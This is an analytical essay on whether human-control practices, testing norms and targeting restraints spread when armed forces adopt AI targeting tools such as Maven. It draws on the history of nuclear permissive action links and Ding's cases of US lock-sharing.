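# Do safety constraints spread with military AI? Evidence from earlier weapons and from AI decision-support tools

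## What can spread when an armed force adopts an AI decision-support tool

Armed forces get much of their technology from one another. They buy a tool that another force developed, receive it from an ally, copy it, or build something similar after watching it work. This process is usually called diffusion. The state where the tool first appeared, the originating state, has normally also set some rules on who must approve its output, how well it must perform before troops rely on it, and what they may not attack with it. When another state, the adopting state, takes up the tool, those rules may spread with it unchanged, spread in a changed form, or not spread at all.

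AI decision-support systems are software that sorts data, proposes targets or suggests courses of action to the people who make the decision. Several armed forces have reportedly used such systems in recent wars, and NATO bought one in 2025, so it now matters whether safety constraints spread with them. A constraint here means any feature, rule or habit that limits how people use a military tool.

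### From a sensor to a strike

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-written decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer from the same inputs. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data, which lets them handle drone video or intercepted speech but also makes a particular output hard to explain. Many are not used directly in attacks. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties. But mistakes in targeting can kill civilians most directly.

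Maven Smart System is targeting and command software that Palantir makes for US forces and NATO. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. If a truck carrying a rocket launcher stood at the edge of a village, the system would handle it roughly as follows. Satellites, drones, radars and signals intercepts feed data into a single map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, finds the truck in live video and puts a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the image and confirms or rejects the label. Once confirmed, the truck can become a nominated target, meaning a candidate for attack that still needs approval.

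Someone then has to check who else is near the target. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes another Palantir tool that searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search supports collateral damage estimation, the standard procedure a force uses to predict the civilian harm from a strike and decide who must approve it. Meanwhile, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Lawyers review the case, and a commander decides, because the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, gives commanders final approval authority, as Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the effect through the same sensors.

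Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several states' published doctrine into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. They place current and near-future AI tools in the last three phases and regard AI help with setting goals as mostly an aspiration. Within this cycle, Wood and colleagues distinguish processing intelligence from nominating targets. Even if two programs make the same number of mistakes, an analyst who relies on one to rank which people belong on a target list may have handed over part of a moral and legal judgement, while an analyst who relies on the other to spot trucks has handed over a tedious search.

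An autonomous weapon system differs, at least on paper, from a decision-support system. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so it operates only in the mission phase. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun also show that the distinction can be unclear. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so itself. The settings and the orders determine which kind of system it is. A decision-support tool can also become something close to an autonomous weapon without any change to its code if the operator approves every recommendation, since people tend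 to trust automated output over their own reasoning (automation bias).

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even in the United States. This affects diffusion because the formal rules mostly apply to weapons. The main US policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend it to software for target development and operational planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far that duty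 extends to decision-support software. An adopting state could therefore introduce a targeting program with less formal scrutiny than it would give a missile.

### Three kinds of constraint and where they sit

The truck's path through the system contains an example of each kind of constraint that matters here.

A human-control practice is what operators and commanders actually do to check, approve, refuse or stop a machine's output, such as the analyst's look at the yellow box.

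A testing norm is an expectation about what developers must show a system can do, and under which conditions, before a force fields it. The conditions matter because accuracy can change with them, as it did in early tests of Maven. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A US Senate bill from Elissa Slotkin would set a rule for acting on such results by requiring that AI systems for the use of force make errors no more often than trained human operators. Software that identified tanks no better than early Maven would not meet that requirement.

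A targeting restraint limits what a force may attack or how much civilian harm it accepts. The clearest example in the truck's case is the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

Each kind can sit in the software, in the organisation that uses it, or in law, and often in all three at once:

| Constraint | In the software | In the organisation | In law |
|---|---|---|---|
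| Human-control practice | A screen on which an analyst confirms or rejects each label | The manual's rule that a commander gives final approval | Commanders' responsibility for the strikes they order |
| Testing norm | A model identifier that tells users which tested version they are running | Trials against human analysts, in snow as well as in sunshine | Legal review of new weapons, where it covers the tool |
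| Targeting restraint | A compulsory search of the no-strike list | The choice of search radius, and of who must approve | The duties to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm to them and take precautions |

The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the chain a force may use AI, according to a CNN report on the website of TV station KTVZ.

One of these parts can easily spread without the others, as Palantir's collateral check shows. The software requires operators to run the check, and the data always include the US military's global No Strike List. The customer chooses the search radius, the other data sets and how many times the check runs. Two forces could therefore own the same product while one searches 50 metres around each target and the other searches 500 metres, which covers a hundred times the area. The No Strike List also goes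 out of date, so even the compulsory part of the check depends on people updating it.

Some constraints are unwritten. CSIS reports that in US exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the conventional process had checks and balances built in, with many planners and a range of expertise. A force that buys the software to reduce staff loses those checks even if its rules stay the same.

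A legal requirement can also outlast the organisational capacity to carry it out. Congress required the Pentagon to create a centre for civilian protection, and the second Trump administration, which has tried to close it, needs Congress to change the law first. But according to Just Security, the administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing civilian harm. AI companies' terms of use can be similarly weak in practice. According to a commentary from Fudan University, no single company can enforce its usage policy when a military draws on several suppliers at once, and the effective limits shift to procurement terms and the rules of classified networks.

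### The routes

How a tool reaches the adopting state affects which of these parts arrive with it. A buyer gets working software and a contract, which can include use conditions (terms that limit what the buyer may do with the product), but not the seller's staff officers or their habits. Allies who share a system or fight alongside its owner are more exposed to those habits, and sometimes they get the owner's standard whether they chose it or not. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Australian commanders deployed with partners in practice operate to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. Training affects the organisation directly, so instructors can pass on a way of checking targets even to a force that never acquires the software.

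Anyone who gets a program through theft, a leak or reverse engineering may obtain the code without a contract, manual or instructor, and can delete any checks it contains. Open publication is lawful, but it also puts the material beyond its maker's control. The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. One US company built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, and advertised that it could help choose munitions for a target. Publication can also spread constraints. The US Air Force, NATO and Australia have published targeting doctrine that any other staff college can read.

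The last route is imitation, in which a force builds its own version of what it has seen another force do, in a war or in news coverage of one. From a distance, it can see mostly the pace and results of the other force's operations, because the review of each target happens out of view. Commercial supply makes imitation easier, and Just Security expects the growing availability of commercial AI to spread the risks to more states and to armed groups. Real cases often mix routes. For example, a force may buy the software, learn some procedures from an ally and pick up the rest from the news.

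### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

A rule might require an analyst to examine each AI label before the labeled object goes onto a target list. Four things can happen to that rule after another armed force acquires the tool.

The adopting force may keep the safety constraint in full. A matching sentence in its manual is weak evidence of this. Evidence from practice is better, such as records of labels that analysts rejected, enough staff for the volume of targets, and exercises in which analysts catch false targets planted by the examiners.

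The adopting force may adapt the rule, either tightening it, for instance by requiring a second reviewer for strikes near housing, or loosening it, for instance by letting one analyst approve labels in batches. Its written procedure then differs from the other force's, and its practice follows its own version. A record of the adaptation therefore also needs to show whether it tightened or loosened the constraint.

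The adopting force may keep the rule only on paper, with a manual that requires analysts to examine the image and analysts who click "confirm" without doing so. Signs of this would be approval times too short to study an image, testimony from operators, or planted errors that analysts miss. A very low rejection rate alone is ambiguous, because a good model would also produce one.

The adopting force may instead drop the rule. The procedure is then missing from both its doctrine and its practice, or a technician has switched off the confirmation step. This failure is sometimes easier to establish, because a missing rule or a disabled function can leave evidence in documents, contracts or code.

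Constraints that exist only on paper are much harder to identify, because the public evidence looks the same as it does for constraints that work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and AI does not make lethal ones. That would be true whether a force's analysts study every image or approve by reflex. Strike totals do not show how carefully people reviewed the targets either. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. One team reviewing them in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working in parallel would have had about 72 minutes, and planners may have vetted many of the targets before the war began. Outsiders would need staffing figures and time logs to judge the review, and armed forces seldom release either.

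AI decision-support tools are hard to study because the technology is opaque and government secrecy surrounds it, a combination the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box" (cited in DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*). Nadibaidze and colleagues write that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise role of a decision-support system in a particular use of force, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge "educated guesswork" about some systems. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, counts at least $75 billion for US military AI programmes since 2016, but this figure leaves out secret programmes and those where the extent of AI use is unclear.

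Investigators can use casualty records to test official claims about results, but the records cannot show whether an analyst looked at the label. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

Any such comparison also needs a date, because the originating state's rules can change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that makes it possible to use AI more in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). An ally that still follows the earlier American procedure may now be more restrictive than the United States.

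An adopting state can also aim to be stricter than the partner whose tool it uses. The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from a partner's AI model and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia's published doctrine does not yet contain an answer. The article proposes interim procedures, including a second approving authority for partner-provided recommendations and a scripted question on whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike regardless of the standard in the partner's tool.

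## Why an adopting force keeps or drops a constraint

When an armed force adopts another's targeting software, it also decides, deliberately or by default, how many of the other's safety constraints to adopt. Political scientists have long studied why armed forces copy one another's weapons and methods. They have seldom written about safety rules, but their theories have implications for which constraints an adopting force will keep.

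### Whom a constraint protects

Whether a force keeps a constraint depends heavily on who suffers without it. Some constraints protect the force itself by preventing friendly fire, unauthorised use or breakdowns during an operation. Others, such as limits on civilian harm, mainly protect people outside the force. Many do both. Checking that a truck carries a rocket launcher before striking it keeps the attacker from wasting a missile and protects a farmer who drives a similar truck. Estimating how many people live nearby helps the attacker much less, because a strike on a genuine target succeeds militarily whether or not they survive.

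A commander may still care about the neighbours, out of conscience or because their deaths could lead to a prosecution, anger an ally or turn the local population against the force. But those consequences come later and are less certain than the harm from a missile that hits the commander's own troops.

A force may have reason to keep some human-control practices and drop others. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) lists purposes people have proposed for human control over the use of force: correcting a system's errors, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, deliberately slowing decisions, keeping someone accountable and protecting human dignity. Almost any commander wants someone to correct errors, but far fewer want slower decisions. Two forces can therefore both endorse "human control" while intending to keep different parts of it.

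### Cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) explains the spread of new ways of fighting by whether states have the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

Horowitz applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, where he uses the aircraft carrier to show why money is not enough. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, because it is very difficult to launch and recover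 aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet. *The Diffusion of Military Power* presents nuclear weapons as the reverse case, because they are very expensive but have low organisational barriers.

AI software can be easy to adopt on both counts. Training a model may take costly hardware, but running the finished model takes far less computing power, and it spreads like other software. Horowitz also judged Project Maven, the US programme to automate the analysis of drone video, easier to adopt than uses of AI that would reshape a force, because it did not disrupt any high-status military job.

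Horowitz was explaining how whole methods of war spread, but his theory can also be applied to a single constraint by estimating what it takes to adopt. A compulsory database search inside the program costs the buyer almost nothing. A rule that someone must study each target for half an hour requires salaries, training, a career path for people who are good at it and a commander who is willing to wait. On this theory, constraints in the software should spread with the tool, and constraints that need staff should spread more slowly, regardless of whom they protect.

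The less organisational change a tool requires, the faster it can spread, but the less it forces the adopting state to build up the staff who would check it. Wealth helps a state pay for reviewers, but Horowitz finds that rich states often struggle to adopt innovations that require major organisational change.

### Rivals and models

What a force keeps depends on what it wants to keep as well as on its capacity. In the best-known account of what forces want, Kenneth Waltz argued that competition pushes states to copy the most successful among them. In a passage quoted in *The Security Imaginary* (Pretorius, 2008), he wrote that states imitate the military methods "contrived by the country of greatest capability and ingenuity", and only a lack of information or resources holds them back. Resende-Santos (2007) developed the argument using the cases of Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which built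 modern mass armies on European models around the start of the twentieth century.

If Waltz is right, a state copies a constraint when it believes the constraint helped the state it is imitating to win. It would copy an identification check that visibly saved aircraft from friendly fire. It would copy a careful review of civilian harm only if it knew the review took place and thought that restraint contributed to the victory.

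Other scholars doubt that armed forces copy mainly to win. Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, as Horowitz recounts it, shows that militaries often mimic the form of stronger ones even when doing so is against their interest. *The very model of the major modern military* (Eyre 1997) builds on Eyre's earlier work with Mark Suchman and compares acquiring modern weapons to acquiring a flag, because both assert that a country is a sovereign state. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems*, note that states regularly import major weapons they do not need for their security, and examine status as a possible reason. Emily Goldman's *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) describes how news of military practices travels through the example of innovating states and through cross-border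 social networks.

A force that copies others to raise its standing will copy what foreign officers and diplomats can see. With AI, it could publish ethical principles, put a legal adviser in the operations room and add a sentence about human judgement to the manual, but skip the unseen work of studying each image. Legitimacy theory therefore explains constraints that exist only on paper better than competition does, since a state that copied only to win would have little reason to keep a rule it did not follow. But a force can also gain prestige from speed. In his AI strategy, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force, and an ally that wants to look modern may copy that ambition along with the ethical principles, or instead of them.

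### What the adopting force already believes

Both accounts treat the adopting force as copying others, whereas *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) gives the adopter a more active role. Acharya studied how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) handled two foreign proposals in the 1990s. The first was for a security institution covering the wider region, based on a European idea of common security. ASEAN accepted it in a modified form built around its own ways of working. The second, which would have loosened the members' rule against interfering in one another's internal affairs, produced only weak policy instruments.

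Acharya uses the term "localisation" for successfully adapting a foreign norm to local beliefs. Local actors attach the norm to a rule they already accept (grafting) and cut away the parts that do not fit (pruning). This is likely to work if existing beliefs seem inadequate but not discredited, if respected insiders argue for the change, and if the foreign norm has something in common with a local one. In one of his examples, supporters of a less provocative military posture in the Soviet defence community revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so they would not seem to be borrowing Western ideas.

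An army that already makes artillery observers confirm a position before the guns fire could add a check of AI labels to that rule. An adopting force has more room to change limits on civilian harm. It might keep the procedure for estimating civilian deaths and change only the number of expected deaths at which a strike needs a general's approval. Its forms would then look the same as the originating state's, but its rules would permit much more harm, or much less.

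The beliefs that matter may belong to one service or branch rather than the whole country. Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter*, asked why some international restraints held in the Second World War while others, such as the rules on submarine attacks, collapsed. He attributed much of the difference to organisational culture, which shapes how a military perceives its situation and decides how to respond. On this view, a constraint lasts if it fits the organisation's preferred way of fighting.

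In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) describes a case from his time as an Army aviation officer. Infantry units valued the Shadow drone for its intelligence. When the Army moved it to helicopter units, one officer said the aim was to get its operators to adopt a "gun pilot mentality", and aviation units came to see the drone as a liability. Steckler uses the case to explain a failed adoption, but it also suggests that an intelligence branch that values accuracy and an artillery branch that values firing quickly could develop different habits with the same targeting software.

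Culture can also undermine a constraint that everyone supports. Pretorius cites a Singaporean army officer who wrote in 1992 that criticism from below was extremely rare and that subordinates' fear of speaking up would take a long time to dispel. That was one officer's opinion, and writers in Singapore's military journals were calling for more decentralised command. Still, a rule that lets a junior analyst reject a target has little effect in a force where juniors do not contradict their seniors.

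The theories imply different fates for the two kinds of constraint:

| Theory | Constraints that protect the user | Constraints that mainly protect others |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity | Cheap ones spread; a costly test range may not | A database search spreads; a staffed review may not |
| Competition | They spread if they seem to have helped the model state win | They disappear if they cost time, unless restraint itself seems to win wars |
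| Legitimacy | Visible ones spread, with little attention to whether they work | They spread widely on paper, as the mark of a respectable force |
| Localisation | They attach easily to existing rules on command and friendly fire | They change to fit local views of acceptable harm |
| Organisational culture | They last where they suit the branch's preferred way of fighting | They last where officers regard restraint as part of their profession |

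### Reliability or speed

Two broad expectations about military AI draw on these theories and point in opposite directions.

One view is that useful constraints will spread through self-interest. Armed forces want tools that work and that they can control, because their own soldiers are at risk otherwise. In Vietnam, US marines had to rely on the hastily fielded M-16 rifle, which was highly prone to failure. Horowitz argues that whether senior leaders trust a technology, and so use it, depends partly on how predictable and explainable it is. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Governments have an even stronger interest in preventing use without orders, which is why some put coded locks on nuclear weapons. If this view is right,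 nobody has to export testing or an off switch, because an adopting force that did not receive them would develop its own.

This argument is weaker for rulers who distrust their own soldiers. Horowitz suggests that autocracies may want to hand some military decisions to algorithms so that they rely less on people. Such a ruler wants an obedient tool and may see an analyst who can refuse a target as a threat.

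The opposite expectation is that rivalry will lead forces to drop any constraint that slows them down. If one side can strike a mobile missile launcher ten minutes after finding it and the other needs an hour, the slower side will often strike after the launcher has moved. Both sides might prefer a war in which everyone checks targets carefully. But neither can see how carefully the other is checking, and a side that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

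According to a US official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. As the software gets faster, human review accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the pressure to shorten it grows. Forces have already saved time on testing. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and now takes as little as two weeks. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%.

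Pressure for speed does not always lead a force to shorten its checks. American pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so the same armed forces can also lengthen a check. Speed may also be worth less than its advocates assume. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and Steckler judges that this did not bring strategic success. A rival that agreed with him would have less reason to give up its own checks.

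The Pentagon's cuts to testing show that a force may drop even constraints that protect its own troops. Two former directors of testing warned that the cuts risked leaving the force with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The two expectations therefore cannot be reconciled by assuming that self-interest preserves the constraints that protect the user and speed removes the rest. The cuts may have happened because the officials who gain from faster purchases are not the soldiers who depend on the results.

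Ukraine's shorter tests are easier to defend. Its drones are cheap, and a soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it". Use in combat replaces part of the test. This works because a crew notices when its drone loses its signal or crashes. But the crew may not notice harm to civilians. If it hits the wrong house, the strike may look successful, and the force may learn of the error only through an investigation, if at all. So even a force that corrects its tools quickly may fix only the faults that hurt it. This seems to me the main reason to expect forces to keep constraints that protect themselves more often than constraints that protect civilians.

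### The same rule with less time behind it

A constraint can also weaken without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose a targeting cell has 20 reviewers who each work 10 hours a day. The manual requires a reviewer to examine every target before a commander approves it. Each examination takes 30 minutes, so the cell can examine 400 targets a day.

New software then nominates 1,000 targets a day. If the same 20 people review them all, their 12,000 minutes allow 12 minutes per target. To keep the half-hour review, the force would need 50 reviewers, or the commander would have to leave 600 nominations a day unreviewed and unattacked. The manual stays the same in every case, so a foreign officer who read it would find the constraint intact.

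Whether twelve minutes is enough depends on how reviewers used the other 18 of their original 30 minutes. The check loses nothing if they spent that time searching for files that the software now puts on the screen, but it loses a large part if they spent it watching who went in and out of a building. Twelve minutes is also an average, so the cell could give 250 difficult targets the full 30 minutes and still have six minutes for each of the other 750.

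Nominating more targets lets more errors through even if reviewers catch the same share of them. Suppose 5% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch four out of five errors. Then 400 nominations include 20 errors, of which four get through, and 1,000 include 50, of which ten get through. If reviews also get shorter and catch only three out of five errors, 20 of the 50 get through, five times as many as with 400 nominations.

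Bode argues that something similar has happened to the norm of human control. States' declarations don't specify how good that control must be, so in her account the standard comes from how states design and use their systems. She traces the pattern from air defences, whose operators may have only seconds to decide, through loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, to AI decision-support systems. People remain involved in all of them, but with less time and less understanding of what the machine is doing. She concludes that over decades states have come to treat this reduced control as appropriate, although none set out to lower the standard.

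One of her examples is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that its manufacturer, STM, advertised as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision, STM insisted that an operator carries out its missions. As with the Patriot, a buyer could drop the human check by switching modes, without altering the weapon.

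There are two reasons to be cautious about Bode's conclusion. First, the lower standard may have been unintended, but some of the steps towards it were deliberate. She recounts that designers automated air defences because they thought people were too slow to stop low-flying missiles. Second, what armed forces do may differ from what they think is right. Officers who give each target 12 minutes may wish they had the staff to spend longer, in which case the norm is stronger than their conduct suggests.

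An adopting force, though, may find the difference hard to see. If its officers train beside the illustrative cell after the software arrives, they will learn that a proper review takes 12 minutes. If their own software later doubles nominations and their staff stays the same, reviewers will have six minutes per target, and the manual will still require them to examine every one.

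## Constraints built into the weapon: nuclear locks

A rule requiring human review weakens when reviewers run short of time, even if nobody changes the rule. One alternative is to build the constraint into the device, so that the device will not work without authorization. The best-documented example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began putting these locks on its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. Over the next four decades, it gave some other nuclear states much more help with this kind of technology than it gave others.

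### Why the locks went to Europe first

American nuclear warheads first reached Europe in September 1954, and three years later NATO agreed on rules for them. According to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), American custodians were to stay with the warheads and keep them apart from the allies' aircraft and missiles until the United States released them. In 1960 a congressional committee found that these controls often "existed more in theory than in practice". Some allies could have launched the weapons on their own, especially the weapons on aircraft ready for immediate take-off.

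At some bases the control amounted to a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*). The inspectors asked one sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Some officials thought the existing safeguards were good enough. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, passed on a task force's view that protection against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure was adequate. But in May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported that locks were feasible and cheap. He listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty:

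- stop a single deranged person;
- meet the legal and political requirement of US control;
- prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle;
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner expected the available hardware to protect well against a lone individual and to deter troops from acting without orders. He did not think it could fully protect a stolen weapon, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock.

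He also priced five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million, which covered the weapons of American forces committed to NATO as well as those assigned to allies. He gave the order on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority.

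On longer-range missiles and most bombs, the first lock was an electro-mechanical switch that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Although the lock was built into the weapon, its effect depended on who the organisation using it allowed to know the number. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the number, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready to fire as it had been before.

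The organisation could also make the lock worthless. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, wrote that the unlock code was set to 00000000 until 1977, and that this was apparently an open secret. His account seems to concern missiles in American silos rather than bombs in Europe. If it is right, the United States had real locks in place for about 15 years without any effective constraint from them.

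The locks improved over time. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and a thief who tried one every five seconds could try them all in about 14 hours. Later versions use six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also put the lock deep inside the warhead, so that trying to bypass it would ruin the weapon. Even in the United States, the better locks spread slowly. In the early 1980s, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had four-digit locks.

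No version of the lock covers every stage of a weapon's life. According to War on the Rocks, crews unlock the warheads of silo-based and submarine-launched missiles before mounting them, so other controls have to prevent an unauthorised launch after that.

### Ding's four cases

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States helped some nuclear states, but not others, with safety and security devices. A state with good devices has an obvious reason to share them, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere would threaten other countries.

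Ding argues that willingness alone is not enough to transfer a complex device. Competent engineers who hear about a simple device can design their own, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. To pass on this knowledge, engineers from the two sides have to meet repeatedly and trust each other enough to work out what they can discuss without giving away secrets about their weapons.

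He tested this on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

From 1961 to 1963, the United States shared the concept of the lock with the Soviet Union through a speech and the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. The concept was that a weapon could require a code from higher command, and Soviet engineers could understand it without an American lock or instructor. This required little trust because little sensitive information was shared.

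China asked for American help with nuclear locks in the 1990s and did not get it. By then the best American locks were part of the warhead's design, so explaining them fully would have revealed something about the bomb. According to Ding, the two countries' engineers had not built the working relationship that would have let them handle this safely.

They had met as far back as the 1970s, though, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Chinese delegations toured Los Alamos in 1978 and 1979. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, Agnew, by then the laboratory's director, told the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang that he was interested in "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. After leaving the laboratory, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur test site, where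 he walked through the tunnels and collected rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse.

These contacts are compatible with Ding's theory, but they show how hard its conditions are to meet. The early visits mostly concerned basic physics, fusion and energy, and Los Alamos kept its guests away from classified work. The two sides got to know each other but got no practice discussing warheads.

Domestic politics could also explain the refusal more simply. Hecker disputes a common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by stealing US secrets. An administration facing that belief at home would have had reason to refuse help with warheads, however well the engineers got on.

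Pakistan received a $100 million basic security package between 1998 and 2003, but no locks. This fits the theory as the Soviet case does, because a state can protect a site better without showing anyone the inside of a weapon.

The United States went much further with Russia. From 1994 to 2007, specialists from the two countries took part in the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, a programme for discussing how to prevent accidents and unauthorised access. Ding uses the exchange as a case of complex knowledge passing between former enemies, which depended on sustained technical cooperation. But Russia was an unusual recipient because it had inherited a large arsenal that already had locks. The exchange is therefore evidence that experienced weapons engineers can learn from one another, but it does not show whether a newcomer could have learned as much.

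### Why both sides hesitated

A state that explains how its lock works gives the recipient hints about how to defeat it. The recipient also risks revealing secrets, because foreign engineers can hardly help fit a modern lock without learning how the warhead fires. A government that thinks it may one day have to deter the United States would be unwise to share that information with American engineers.

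The supplier could instead hand over a finished lock in a sealed box, but the recipient may then fear that the box contains a hidden "kill switch" that would let the supplier disable the weapon in a crisis. The fear is reasonable because a good lock of the later type already has a mechanism that can permanently disable the warhead after tampering or too many wrong codes. The recipient could not open the box to check whether an extra code or signal also triggered this mechanism, so it would have to trust the supplier.

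In Pakistan's case, American officials also objected because they feared that greater control over launch would encourage the country to keep its weapons at a higher level of readiness, which could increase the overall risk, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). A state without locks may store its warheads apart from its missiles because it does not trust anyone in the field with a complete weapon. Locks would allow it to deploy complete weapons to the field.

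The American experience suggests that this objection is sound but incomplete. The US military resisted locks for a long time and accepted them partly because headquarters could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Dispersal also has a safety benefit, since a country has less reason to fire early if an enemy cannot destroy its weapons on the ground. Whether a lock reduces the danger therefore depends on what the recipient would do without it, and American officials could only guess at that in Pakistan's case.

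These obstacles do little to explain why Britain, one of Washington's closest allies, armed its own bombs differently. Kennedy's order covered American weapons assigned to British aircraft. But Sokolski and Tertrais's book recounts that crews armed Britain's own WE-177 bomb, which Britain withdrew in 1998, by turning a bicycle-lock key. When the book came out in 2013, British submarine commanders could still launch their missiles without outside input.

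France also chose its own approach, although it had more cause for concern. During the attempted coup in Algiers in April 1961, rival loyalties put control of a French nuclear device in doubt. Even so, France's early command arrangements were rudimentary, and Charles de Gaulle thought his voice was distinctive enough for commanders to recognize his orders.

So the American lock spread to weapons that the United States still owned, but allies that owned their warheads decided for themselves whether to use one. A government may reasonably go without locks if it trusts its officers and worries more that an enemy will kill the people who hold the codes. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who contributed to Sokolski and Tertrais, describes the underlying problem as a conflict between "always" and "never", because the weapon should always fire on a proper order and never fire without one. Any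 lock makes unauthorized firing less likely but adds some risk that the weapon will fail to fire when properly ordered.

### Did the shared idea lead to Soviet locks?

Ding's study is better at explaining when the United States was willing and able to share than at showing what the recipients did afterwards. This matters most in the Soviet case, where sharing was easiest and the apparent benefit was large. Ding infers from limited evidence that the Soviet Union had adopted locks by the end of the 1960s.

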